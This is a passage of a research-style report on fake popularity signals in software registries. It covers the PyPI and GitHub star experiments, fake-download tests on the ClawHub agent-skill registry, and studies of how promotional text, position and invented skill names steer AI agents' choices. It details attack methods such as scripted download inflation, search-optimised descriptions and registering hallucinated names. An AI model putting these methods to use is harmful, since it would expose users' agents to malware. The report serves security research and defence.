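The gap stayed between 72 and 75 while the untouched packages nearly doubled their downloads. To test for a trend over the full 145 days, the researchers fitted this equation:

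median downloads = a + b × faked + c × days + d × (faked × days)

"Faked" is 1 for packages with fake downloads and 0 for the others. In the equation, b is the initial gap between the two groups, c is the normal daily growth, and d is any extra daily growth in the packages with fake downloads. The estimate of d rounded to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day. Normal growth was 0.8 a day, so the fake downloads could have increased it by roughly an eighth at most.

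The gap was about 75, although adding 100 downloads to every package in a group should raise the group's median by 100. PyPI's logs may have missed some of the scripted downloads. Shen and colleagues treat the two numbers as approximately equal and do not explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that PyPI does not show download counts on its package pages. Stufft's *PyPI Download Counts* announced their removal from the website, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives inflation by scripts as one reason for leaving them out. The counts are in a public dataset, but few people are likely to check it before installing a small package. The more precise experiment therefore faked a number that most users probably never saw. The experiment with visible numbers had too few packages to give a precise answer.

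### Why the average could not rule out large effects

A median can stay nearly the same even when a few packages gain a lot. If fake downloads made one package in 50 very popular and did nothing for the others, an attacker who published 50 malicious packages might be very satisfied with that result.

An average would include that one success, but the averages here were far too noisy to detect it. One month after the fake downloads, the untouched packages had a mean of about 238,000 downloads and a median of 81. A few very popular packages accounted for most of the total, so the averages depended heavily on which group those packages happened to fall into. The group with fakes averaged about 90,000 more downloads per package, with a confidence interval from 238,000 fewer to 417,000 more. Averages this noisy would not show even the 100 downloads that the researchers had added themselves.

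Over the whole period, the interval for the average reached 4,211 extra downloads per package per day, or about 611,000 in total. The interval is too wide to put a useful limit on the effect, and it is not evidence that 100 fake downloads could produce 611,000 real ones.

The average result of the star experiment is misleading. Packages with bought stars had far more downloads on average, but the group happened to include Google's firebase-functions, which had more than 500,000 downloads by the end of October. Google had announced Python support for the service two days before the experiment began.

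Shen and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could look for rare successes more effectively. For example, they could take packages that had under 100 downloads before the experiment and compare how many in each group later passed 1,000.

### Persuading people and moving up a list

These experiments tested whether a fake count influences people who see it, not the effect of raising an item's rank. The researchers kept the number of stars too low to put a repository on GitHub's Trending page. The 100 fake downloads were also far below the 5,000 a month needed for PyPI's trending list, according to Stufft (2017) in *FYI*.

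Fake counts have more scope to change an item's position in other marketplaces. npm has let visitors sort search results by downloads since December 2024 (Gooding, 2024, *npm Updates Search Experience with New Objective Sorting Options*). Fake downloads could move a package up that list even if the count itself persuaded nobody. Open VSX also uses downloads in its relevance score.

Some experimental evidence suggests that position matters more than displayed counts. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014) tested position with the counts hidden, which Salganik and colleagues' song-download experiment did not. Hogg and Lerman paid people 12 cents to recommend stories from a list of 100 about science. Some participants saw the stories in random order without vote counts, which let the researchers estimate how much attention each position received. The top story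 got about five times as much attention as one in the middle.

Other participants saw how many votes each story already had. After adjusting for position and for how appealing each story was, Hogg and Lerman found that stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes as those with the lowest. Position had a larger effect, with about a fourfold difference between the best and worst positions. The estimate for the highest counts is based on only 165 observations, and the counts came from real votes rather than random assignment. Recommending a story also carries less risk than installing software.

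Suppose 100 people see an extension in the middle of a list and five install it. A fake count that makes each viewer 20% more likely to install it would add one user. Moving it to the top, where it gets five times the views, would add 20. The results for Python packages provide almost no evidence about the effect of a higher position.

The number of fakes may matter too. WhiteCobra planned 50,000 fake downloads per extension, 500 times as many as each package received in the second experiment. Shen and colleagues accept that a larger or longer campaign might work, but they kept the numbers small for ethical reasons, since the package owners had not agreed to take part.

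### The market in fake stars

The 50 stars per package were closer to what attackers buy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports that sellers charged between $0.10 and about $2 per star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. Some promised delivery within hours. The cheapest was the shop Shen and colleagues had used, where their 1,250 stars would have cost $125 at the 2024 price. People also trade stars with each other, and some companies have offered gifts in exchange for them.

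Hao He and colleagues built a tool to search GitHub's public activity records for two signs of fake stars: accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days of each other. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. In 18,617 repositories, suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and over 10% of the all-time total. These repositories had 3.81 million suspected fake stars, an average of about 205 each.

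Fake starring grew quickly in 2024. That July, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

He and colleagues conclude that most fake stars promote short-lived malware repositories. This is plausible, but they could not inspect most of the code because 90% of the repositories with fake stars had disappeared from GitHub by the time they checked, compared with 5% of a random sample of others. Many of the missing repositories were named after pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, like malicious repositories that were still online. Some may have disappeared for other reasons, such as copyright complaints. Of 299 surviving repositories sampled at random, excluding any that had trended or were linked to a published package, 31% were spam or phishing.

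Not everyone who buys fake stars is an attacker. Start-ups, for example, may buy them to impress investors. Among the surviving repositories that the researchers classified, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

Few of these campaigns reached the places where developers usually find software. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub's Trending page, 16 of them spam or phishing, and 229 were linked to packages in a registry such as npm or PyPI. The Trending figure is probably too low, because the researchers used an archive that covered only five programming languages. He and colleagues think GitHub's ranking filters out most repositories with fake popularity. It may still miss some, since InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending*, from November 2026, reports that fake copies of AI tools were reaching GitHub's popular lists with bought stars.

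### Whether fake stars bring real attention

He and colleagues also examined whether repositories gained more real stars in the months after receiving fake ones, using a regression that accounted for each repository's earlier growth and for lasting differences between repositories.

| Change | Real stars one month later | Two months later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
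| 1% more fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

On these figures, a repository that doubled its monthly fake stars would gain about 5% more real stars the next month. The effect then turns slightly negative. This decline may not matter to an attacker, since 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days.

Even the small short-term gain may not come from the fake stars, because an owner who buys stars may also be advertising the project in other ways. The tool missed about a quarter of the accounts in a known malware campaign, so some of the later "real" stars may also have been fake. The study measured stars, not downloads or infections. Its results are compatible with those of the randomised experiment, which was too small to detect a 5% change.

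Attackers still use fake stars. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that combined fake stars with YouTube videos to spread a program that steals cryptocurrency. The videos presumably brought people to the repository, where the stars may have reassured them. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of stars in a campaign aimed at gamers.

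The popularity of fake stars among attackers is weak evidence that the stars work well, because they cost so little. At 10 cents each, 100 stars for each repository cost $10. If a theft brings in $1,000, one extra victim per 100 repositories would cover the cost.

### Developers and AI agents

Shen and colleagues suggest that developers may be harder to influence than most people. A bad package can break their software, so they have a reason to read its documentation and check whether anyone maintains it. Some also know that stars are for sale. In an earlier experiment on a social news site, fake upvotes raised later ratings overall but not for posts about information technology.

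This explanation may not apply to AI agents that pick and install packages with little human oversight. Shen and colleagues say fake popularity could be more effective with such agents, but they did not test this. They propose giving agents a choice of packages and randomly varying the stars and download counts, which would not require deceiving real users. Two other tests used fake download counts on ClawHub, a registry of agent skills.

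## Two tests that faked download counts on the ClawHub skill registry

ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. Software engineer Peter Steinberger released the agent as Clawdbot in November 2025. It became Moltbot in January 2026 and OpenClaw at the end of that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. The registry was then still called ClawdHub.

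According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone with an old enough GitHub account can publish a skill on the registry. Each listing shows counts of downloads, installs and stars. By May 2026 the registry held about 64,000 skills. It had quickly gained over a million weekly users, according to Raphael's *Site Up. Costs Down*, a blog post from Convex, which supplies ClawHub's database.

Twice in early 2026, security researchers published a harmless skill on ClawHub and faked its download count. Both skills reached the top of a list, and strangers then ran them. This result seems at first to contradict the randomised experiment on PyPI, in which 100 fake downloads per package caused no detectable increase in real ones.

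### What Would Elon Do

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, carried out the first test. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates it to 26 January. His test skill, "What Would Elon Do", promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. People who used it saw a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

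O'Reilly used a script to add more than 4,000 downloads to the skill's count. He told The Stack that the registry did not check for repeat downloads by the same person, and that its website encouraged people to sort by popularity. The skill went to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the test. The agent asks for permission before it acts, but O'Reilly thinks people see so many of these requests that they stop reading them.

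MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but O'Reilly's script made nearly all of them. Lier's *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor* reports 16 real users, all developers, in eight hours, based on a Reddit post by a security researcher. O'Reilly's interviews with The Stack and 404 Media do not give the number of people or the eight hours, so those details are less certain than the seven countries.

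If the figure is right, there was one real user for every 250 fake downloads. That is a poor rate, but fake downloads cost almost nothing, and even 16 developers could be worth a lot to an attacker, given how much an agent can access.

### An Outlook skill with 20,000 fake downloads

Soon after hearing about the flaws O'Reilly had found, Steinberger began fixing them, according to 404 Media. By March, ClawHub limited how often anyone could download and was supposed to count only one download of a skill per hour from each user or internet address. But Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that people could still increase the count without logging in.

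Silverfort, an identity security company, published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and added more than 20,000 fake downloads to its count. Within minutes the skill was first in its category. Over the next six days Silverfort recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies. Each execution sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's domain name, and nothing more sensitive. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub fixed it in less than a day.

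The 3,900 figure counts executions, not people, and an agent might run an email skill every time it checks for new messages. If the average user had the skill for three days and the agent ran it five times a day, 260 people would account for the total. The number of cities suggests that there were at least several dozen users. Silverfort could presumably have counted distinct users from the names it collected, but it reports only executions. Some of those may have come from other researchers or automated scanners trying out a new skill.

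### What a download is worth in search

Downloads affect a skill's position in ClawHub's search results as well as in lists sorted by popularity. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested attacks on skill search using a formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = text match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The text match depends on the words the search and the skill share. For the meaning match, software converts the search and the skill's description into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. A search for "plan my trip" can then find a skill for booking hotels, even if no words match. The last term is the popularity bonus.

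A logarithm grows quickly at first and then very slowly. The table assumes natural logarithms, which is what "log" usually means in program code.

| Downloads | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 579 | 0.51 |
| 4,000 | 0.66 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 |
| 40,000 | 0.85 |

In a random sample of 3,000 skills that Saha and colleagues examined, the average skill had 579 downloads, which add 0.51 to the score. Going from 579 to 20,000 adds only 0.28 more, and another 20,000 adds 0.06. The formula therefore limits the advantage of faking very large counts, but the first few hundred downloads still raise the score considerably. If an established skill has 5,000 downloads and a new one has none, the established skill leads by 0.68 when their text and meaning matches are equally good. With 579 fake downloads, the new skill would remove three-quarters of that lead, and a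 slightly better description could make up the rest.

Half a point matters only when competing skills have similar scores. Zhang, in *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days*, recorded scores for more than 30 searches in March 2026. Skills whose registry name contained the search words scored above 3.0, while the others reached about 2.0 at most. A new skill would need about 268,000 downloads to gain a full point, so fake downloads are a very inefficient way to make up for a badly chosen name. But an attacker can choose a name containing the search words for free, and among skills with such names, half a point could easily decide the order.

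Another test by Saha and colleagues suggests that an hour of early downloads is often enough to cancel the benefit of text added to improve a skill's meaning match. They copied each of the 50 newest skills on ClawHub and added a short text of this kind to each copy. At launch, when neither version had any downloads, the copies scored higher than the originals in 94% of cases. An hour later, the originals had gained some downloads while the copies still had none, and the copies scored higher in only 40% of cases.

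The logarithm doesn't protect a list sorted by downloads, where every fake download counts in full. In January, about 4,000 downloads were enough to rank first in the whole registry. The most downloaded skill later had 311,000, according to a scan by Rotifer, so repeating O'Reilly's test would have taken far more fake downloads. Ranking first in one category would probably still have taken far fewer than ranking first overall.

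### How ClawHub ranks skills now

ClawHub changed its search on 22 March, less than a week after Silverfort's report. Zhang, who read the published code, writes in *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm* that it now looks first for a skill whose registry name exactly matches the search. This helps people who already know which skill they want, but does little for someone who types "email" and chooses from the results.

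The formula from Saha and colleagues dates from after that change but may not be current. The November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *API v1*, the registry's documentation for programmers, does not give the search weights. It lists ways to sort the catalogue, including by downloads, by stars and by a "recommended" order based on engagement and recency. Rewarding recency could give new malicious skills an advantage, as it probably did for the fake Solidity extension on Open VSX, but the size of the effect depends on weights that the documentation also omits.

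ClawHub now sorts skills by downloads even when a program requests them sorted by installs, which are harder to fake. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, a skill's install count is the number of distinct logged-in users who have reported installing it, so 4,000 fake installs would take 4,000 accounts. The count misses people who are not logged in or have turned reporting off. Downloads cover more of the real use, but they are a worse basis for ranking if anyone has a reason to cheat.

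Even a working download counter may not prevent small-scale faking. If ClawHub still counts each address once an hour, one address can add at most 24 downloads a day to a skill. A group like WhiteCobra could easily get 25 addresses, enough to reach the average of 579 downloads in about a day.

### The missing comparison

Neither O'Reilly nor Silverfort published a second skill without fake downloads for comparison, so nobody knows how many people would have run these skills anyway. Silverfort says users began finding and installing its skill after the count went up. That is some evidence of an effect, but the company doesn't say how long the skill had been public before then or how often it was run in that time.

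New skills on ClawHub attract some downloads without any known faking. In Saha and colleagues' test, the share of copies that beat the originals fell by 54 percentage points in an hour, which could happen only if more than half of the original skills had gained at least one download. Some of these downloads may have come from programs that copy the whole catalogue. Still, if O'Reilly's skill gained two users an hour, that may not have been far above normal for a new skill with a catchy name. Silverfort's result is harder to explain by ordinary downloads, but how much harder depends on the number of distinct users.

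Without a baseline, we can't tell how many of the 3,900 executions the fake downloads caused. They caused about 3,100 if Silverfort's skill would have had a fifth as many executions without them, and 1,950 if it would have had half as many. A useful skill for Outlook could plausibly have found some users on its own, but a new skill with no downloads might have been so far down the list that almost nobody saw it.

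The two published tests are also subject to selection bias, because a researcher who faked 20,000 downloads and attracted nobody would have had much less to write about. The tests show that the method can work but provide little evidence of how often it would.

Researchers could easily run a better test by publishing 40 harmless skills, having ClawHub raise the displayed download counts of 20 chosen at random, and comparing installs between the two groups. The registry could count the installs itself, so the skills would need to do only what they promised. This would also avoid a problem with the O'Reilly and Silverfort tests, which both ran test code on the computers of people who had not agreed to it.

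ClawHub may already have the data for another comparison, between installs of the same skills when they appeared in search results and when they did not. About eight hours after the search change of 22 March, Zhang found that ten of his twelve first-place rankings had vanished. He published new version numbers without changing any code, and the rankings returned within about half an hour. The skills' content stayed the same during the hours they were missing, and their download counts presumably changed little, so a fall in installs over that period would indicate how much search position matters. Zhang does not report installs, but ClawHub could check them for every skill affected.

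### Why the results can differ from those on PyPI

| | PyPI experiment | O'Reilly | Silverfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake downloads per item | 100 | Over 4,000 | Over 20,000 |
| Count on the listing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position reached | Too few fakes for the trending list | First in the download chart | First in its category |
| Items with fakes | 4,823 | 1 | 1 |
| Items without fakes | 19,142 | None | None |
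| Result | No detectable extra downloads | Reportedly 16 users in eight hours | About 3,900 executions in six days |

How each registry uses and displays download counts probably matters more than the number of fakes, although O'Reilly used at least 40 times as many per item as the PyPI experiment and Silverfort at least 200 times as many. Under the formula from Saha and colleagues, 100 fake downloads would add 0.37 to a ClawHub skill's score, nearly half as much as 20,000 would. The same number of fakes could therefore have brought a skill many more views on ClawHub but gone almost unnoticed on PyPI, where package pages do not show the count.

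Position is probably the main reason the results differed. In a registry of tens of thousands, an unknown skill gets few views, and so few installs, until something moves it up the list. This fits Hogg and Lerman's experiment with science stories, in which position mattered more than the displayed votes.

The audiences also differ. People who install a small Python package often know its name from reading about it elsewhere, while many ClawHub users arrive with a task in mind and choose from whatever the registry offers. The agent was new and fashionable in early 2026, and O'Reilly told 404 Media that AI tools were attracting people with little experience of building software, who may find it harder to judge a skill by reading it. Sometimes the agent makes the choice, as Silverfort's did when it was asked to find a skill for email and picked the test skill.

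The PyPI researchers also measured the typical package, while O'Reilly and Silverfort each measured one item that had reached the top. Only a few items can be near the top of a list at once, so if thousands of skills each had 20,000 fake downloads, most would gain little.

The results are therefore compatible, and the PyPI finding could hold on ClawHub too. Perhaps hardly anyone chooses a skill for its high download count, and people ran the two test skills only because they were listed first. O'Reilly believes that people take popularity as a sign of safety, but his test and Silverfort's both raised the displayed count and the position together. ClawHub could separate the two effects by hiding the counts from a random half of its visitors while leaving the order of results unchanged. If both halves installed the top skills equally often, hiding the counts would do little to protect people,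 and the ranking would have to change.

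## How agents search for and choose skills

OpenClaw users can ask their agent to find a skill instead of browsing ClawHub themselves. ClawHub ranks the candidates, largely by how closely their text matches the request, and the agent's language model picks one.

### How the registry finds candidates

The lists of numbers that ClawHub compares to match meanings are called embeddings, according to OpenClaw. A model computes them so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. ClawHub computes the skills' lists in advance, as oolong-tea-2026 explains in *sdo skill discovery optimization*. A common measure of similarity is

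similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for travel and one for money. "Plan my trip" might be (0.9, 0.3), a hotel booking skill (0.8, 0.4) and a tax skill (0.1, 0.9). The search would then have a similarity of 0.99 with the hotel skill and 0.42 with the tax skill. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

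Similarity measures what a text is about, so a hotel skill that steals passwords will get the same score as a legitimate one if their descriptions are the same.

Search software finds the right skill much more often if it can read the full instructions. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a test with 80,000 skills in which hiding the instructions reduced accuracy by 37 to 44 percentage points. It also cites a marketplace where 46% of listings had the same name as another listing, ignoring small spelling differences. Registries therefore have good reason to search the full text, but doing so gives publishers more room to add words that improve their ranking.

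### Text that improves a skill's rank

Saha and colleagues added a short text to each of 100 ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories, including email and travel. They then ranked each altered skill against the 20 skills in its category, using embeddings alone. The altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%.

With only about 20 competitors, a skill placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about one time in seven, so the top-three result is more impressive than the top-ten result. When the text had been optimised for a different embedding model from the one used for ranking, only 50% to 62% of altered skills reached the top ten, which is little or no better than chance. A live registry also has far more than 20 skills competing for a broad search like "email", so 80% is probably too high for ClawHub as a whole.

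Counting downloads in the ranking reduced the altered skills' advantage but did not remove it. Under the ClawHub-style score described earlier, altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Those with no downloads nearly always won at launch but lost more often than not an hour later.

The same paper also reports that many malicious skills avoided a blocking verdict from a local imitation of ClawHub's checks.

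### How the model picks from the list

Saha and colleagues tested the second step separately. They gave an agent two versions of the same skill, identical except that one description included a promotional sentence, such as a claim that the skill was trustworthy or actively maintained. Four language models made 2,000 choices each and picked the promoted version 77.6% of the time on average. A model unaffected by the sentence would have picked each version half the time.

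The two steps multiply:

chance of being chosen = chance of appearing in the results × chance of being picked from them

If ten equally good skills appear in the results, each has a 10% chance of being picked. A promoted skill that wins 77.6% of paired choices has odds of about 3.5 to 1 against a single rival. If it has the same advantage over each of its nine rivals, its chance of being picked rises to about 28%. If the added search text also raises its chance of appearing in the results from 50% to 80%, its overall chance of being picked rises from 5% to about 22%. Nobody has measured the two effects together, and the advantage would shrink if the other publishers promoted their skills in the same way.

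*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tests promotional language more strictly, with hypotheses and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The study used tools, which are functions an agent can call. As with skills, the model chooses using descriptions written by the providers. Wang showed two small OpenAI models pairs of tools and added praise that could not be checked to one tool in each pair. Combining four kinds of praise raised that tool's share of choices by 43 to 44 percentage points, and by 31 to 35 points on types of task that Wang had set aside until the analysis was fixed. No single kind of praise had a significant effect on those tasks, though the test could have missed a moderate one.

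Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task (for example, it could send 3 emails when the user needed 120), praise raised the rate at which the smaller model chose it from 16% to 51%. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Honest descriptions can therefore protect users if they make an important difference obvious, but not if a malicious skill claims to do everything its honest rival does.

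Position also affects the model's choice, even when it has read every listing. When Wang's two tools had identical descriptions, the first was chosen 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position in an exploratory test, so ranking first does not help equally with every model. The order made no difference to the smaller OpenAI model when one of the tools covered the wrong region or language.

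A longer list can also make it harder to pick the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared always showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 five tools with adjusting the number to the request. The adjusted lists were usually shorter. On medium-difficulty requests where the right tool was present but not ranked first, the model picked it 77% of the time with the adjusted lists and 61% with five tools. This suggests that if a registry wrongly ranks an honest skill second, the agent won't reliably correct the mistake.

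### Whether agents respond to download counts and stars

Silverfort asked its OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent chose Silverfort's own test skill, which had more than 20,000 fake downloads, and said it had the highest score. OpenClaw's model receives each skill's name, summary and search score, so downloads can influence its choice through the score even if it never receives the download count.

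This was a single trial, and Silverfort does not report repeating it without the fake downloads. The skill's text also contributed to its score and may have been enough to put it first. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its choice, although an agent could plausibly choose the skill with the highest score.

Some agents have explicit instructions to consider popularity. Vercel, a web hosting company, publishes *find-skills*, a skill that helps agents find other skills. A directory page lists about 3.2 million installs for it. The skill instructs agents to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, to be cautious about those with fewer than 100, and to put more trust in official sources. Another copy of the instructions, *find skills*, adds that agents should be sceptical of skills from repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars. These rules may keep agents away from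 some careless attackers' skills, but other attackers can read the rules to learn which numbers to fake.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the download or star counts that a skill registry shows to agents. Shen and colleagues proposed a similar test with code packages. The closest evidence comes from two other settings.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding popularity claims to the description of one of two otherwise identical tools. The table shows the ratio of the model's correct uses of the edited tool to its correct uses of the other.

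| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 10 million users | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Claim to be the most effective, with advice to use it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |

GPT-4.1 chose tools that claimed to be popular slightly more often, while such claims had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The number of users claimed hardly mattered. A plain claim of superiority worked far better, and anyone can write one. Popularity claims had a larger effect on the reasoning model o4-mini, which chose a tool claiming over 100,000 users about twice as often as the original. The ability to reason at length therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model from this kind of claim.

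The provider wrote these claims itself, and only one of the two tools had them. In a registry, every listing has a count, so a model can compare the counts. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with shopping agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They showed the agents eight products at a time and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges.

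All three models were more likely to choose products with more reviews. By the study's estimates, doubling the reviews of a product with a 10% chance of being chosen would raise that chance to about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16% for GPT-4.1. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop had a larger effect, raising the same 10% to 24% for Claude, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-4.1. The agents still favored products in higher positions and products with badges when they received a plain ranked list of data, which is closer than a web page to what a registry sends.

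Fake downloads could therefore influence an agent directly if the registry shows it the counts. It is hard to say how much, because the researchers kept their changes small enough for the products to stay realistic, while an attacker can raise a skill's downloads from zero to 20,000. Choosing a stapler is also different from choosing software that will run on the user's computer.

### Skill names that agents invent

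An attacker may not need a high rank if the agent recommends skills from memory. Language models sometimes recommend skills that don't exist, and anyone could publish a malicious skill under one of those names. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and agents with 15,000 requests. A third of the requests were based on questions from developer forums, and the rest described real published skills.

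All 12 recommended invented skill names, which made up between 6.5% and 62% of the distinct names each recommended. Access to web search did not prevent this, because a search for a plausible name often finds a real product or task with a similar name, even if no such skill exists.

These rates don't measure how often a user would receive a bad recommendation, because they count each name once. A real skill recommended hundreds of times has the same weight as an invented one recommended once. The totals are also hard to reconcile, since the counts for the 12 systems add up to about 18,300 invented names, but the paper reports only 5,669 distinct ones, of which 410 came from more than one system. Even if every system had invented all 410, the counts would add up to only about 10,200. If the smaller total reflects a stricter check, the reported rates are too high.

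An attacker would also have to predict which names a model will invent. Yuan and colleagues gave seven systems the same 500 requests, ten times each. For requests where Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented names, the most frequent one came up in 7.8 of the ten runs on average. Open-weight models were much less consistent, averaging 1.5 to 2. Fifty names covered 96% of Claude's invented recommendations in this test, but real users ask a much wider range of questions than these repeated requests, so 50 names would probably cover far fewer cases.

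The researchers also published a harmless placeholder skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented. In an isolated test environment, the agent recommended that name again, and when the researchers told it to install the skill, it found and installed the placeholder. The test shows that the attack can work, but it involved no real users.

ClawHub's search puts exact name matches first, so if an agent searched for an invented name that an attacker had registered, it would probably see the attacker's skill, even if that skill had no downloads.

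Models invent far fewer skill names when they are given a list of real skills. When Yuan and colleagues gave four models the ten closest matches to each request, the average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even with the list, none of the models named the correct skill more than 16% of the time. An agent that always searches a registry first is therefore less likely to use an invented name, but may still choose the wrong skill.

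### Whether agents are easier to steer than people

The most direct comparison suggests that agents are more sensitive than people to how options are presented. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested language models on a decision task previously given to people, changing the presentation by, for example, labelling one option as the default or making a suggestion. The models responded more strongly to these changes than people had, even after the researchers tried standard ways of making them behave more like human participants. The task did not involve choosing software.

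Other studies show large effects but don't compare agents with people. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that use a computer screen to choose between two products. Preselecting a product raised its share of choices from about 50% to 92%, or to 86% for agents set to reason more. Allouah and colleagues caution that their results can't be compared precisely with results for people, who also respond to position and badges.

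People and agents may respond to position for different reasons. A person may never look at the tenth result, while an agent can read all ten and still favour the first. An agent could compare more options than a person would, but current models don't do this reliably. Telling the shopping agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce its effect. In Wang's exploratory test, a warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of five models.

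Many agents run on the same model, which would make them easier to attack as a group than people are, even if the average agent were no easier to steer than the average person. Before publishing anything, an attacker can privately test descriptions on a model that thousands of people may use, and a sentence that works in those tests is likely to work on many of their agents. People's reactions vary more and are harder to test in secret. But a company can change the behaviour of all its agents with a single update. Allouah and colleagues saw one update to Gemini switch its preference from the bottom row of products to the top.

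Agents are probably easier to steer with wording, at least when the options look equally good. The evidence is weaker for download counts, because popularity claims had little or no effect on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B.

### How far the results apply to agents in use

Most of these experiments forced the agent to choose, often between two nearly identical options. In real use, an agent can decide it doesn't need a new skill. Claude Code recommended nothing for 91% of the requests from Yuan and colleagues, but their instructions encouraged it to leave the answer blank when unsure. Users may also ask for a skill by name, or refuse to install the one the agent suggests.

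Several of the experiments used GPT-4.1 or small models, and newer models may behave differently. The Gemini update shows that a measured preference can quickly go out of date, but not that newer models are harder to manipulate.

Many skills also reach users without a registry search, because developers can copy a skill from another project and their agents can then use it. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced 2.19 million cases of GitHub projects adopting skills. Almost all the copies came from a few repositories, and star counts did not identify which ones. For copied skills, the developers' choice of what to copy matters more than ClawHub's ranking.

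It is also unknown how often agents chose Silverfort's test skill in real use, because the 3,900 executions include both cases where people picked the skill and cases where agents found it for them, in unknown proportions. ClawHub could measure this if its installation tool recorded whether the user had named the skill or the agent had selected it from search results. It could then compare how often each kind of installation involved a skill that ClawHub later removed as malicious.

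## Malicious skills on ClawHub before and after scanning began

The first known malicious skill on ClawHub appeared on 27 January 2026, a day after Jamieson O'Reilly's harmless test. It posed as a trading bot for the betting site Polymarket. Hundreds more followed within a week, most of them part of a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

Publishing a skill took only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no sign that ClawHub scanned uploads, although many skills had malicious instructions in their first paragraph. Most of these skills contained no malware themselves. They told the user to install a "prerequisite" from another website, and that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

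### One week of uploads

The dates below come from OpenSourceMalware, Koi (2026), the Chinese security company Antiy's *ClawHavoc* and, for the start of scanning, Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27–29 January | Attackers publish the first 28 malicious skills |
| 31 January – 2 February | A much larger wave follows, mostly from one publisher |
| 1 February | Koi reports 341 malicious skills |
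| 3 February | An advisory on GitHub says that staff have removed the skills by hand |
| 7 February | OpenClaw announces that VirusTotal will scan every skill |
| 16 February | Koi raises its count to 824 |

Koi had checked all 2,857 skills then in the registry, so about 12% were malicious. It attributed 335 of the 341 to ClawHavoc.

One publisher, hightower6eu, uploaded 354 skills that together had almost 7,000 downloads. Some were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, according to OpenSourceMalware, but the average was about 20 downloads per skill. Many were near-identical copies, such as 28 versions of an "auto-updater" with different random name endings. Such copies can fill a page of search results and push legitimate skills down without any fake downloads.

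More than 3,000 of the publisher's downloads went to about 30 skills named after ClawHub, often misspelled. People who installed them had probably searched for the registry's own tool by name, so text matching may have brought this publisher more victims than the popularity chart did.

The clean-up was incomplete. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, lists eight confirmed malicious skills that were still available on 5 February. One was the Polymarket bot from 27 January, which had therefore been available for at least nine days, including four after Koi's public warning.

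### Why the counts differ

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
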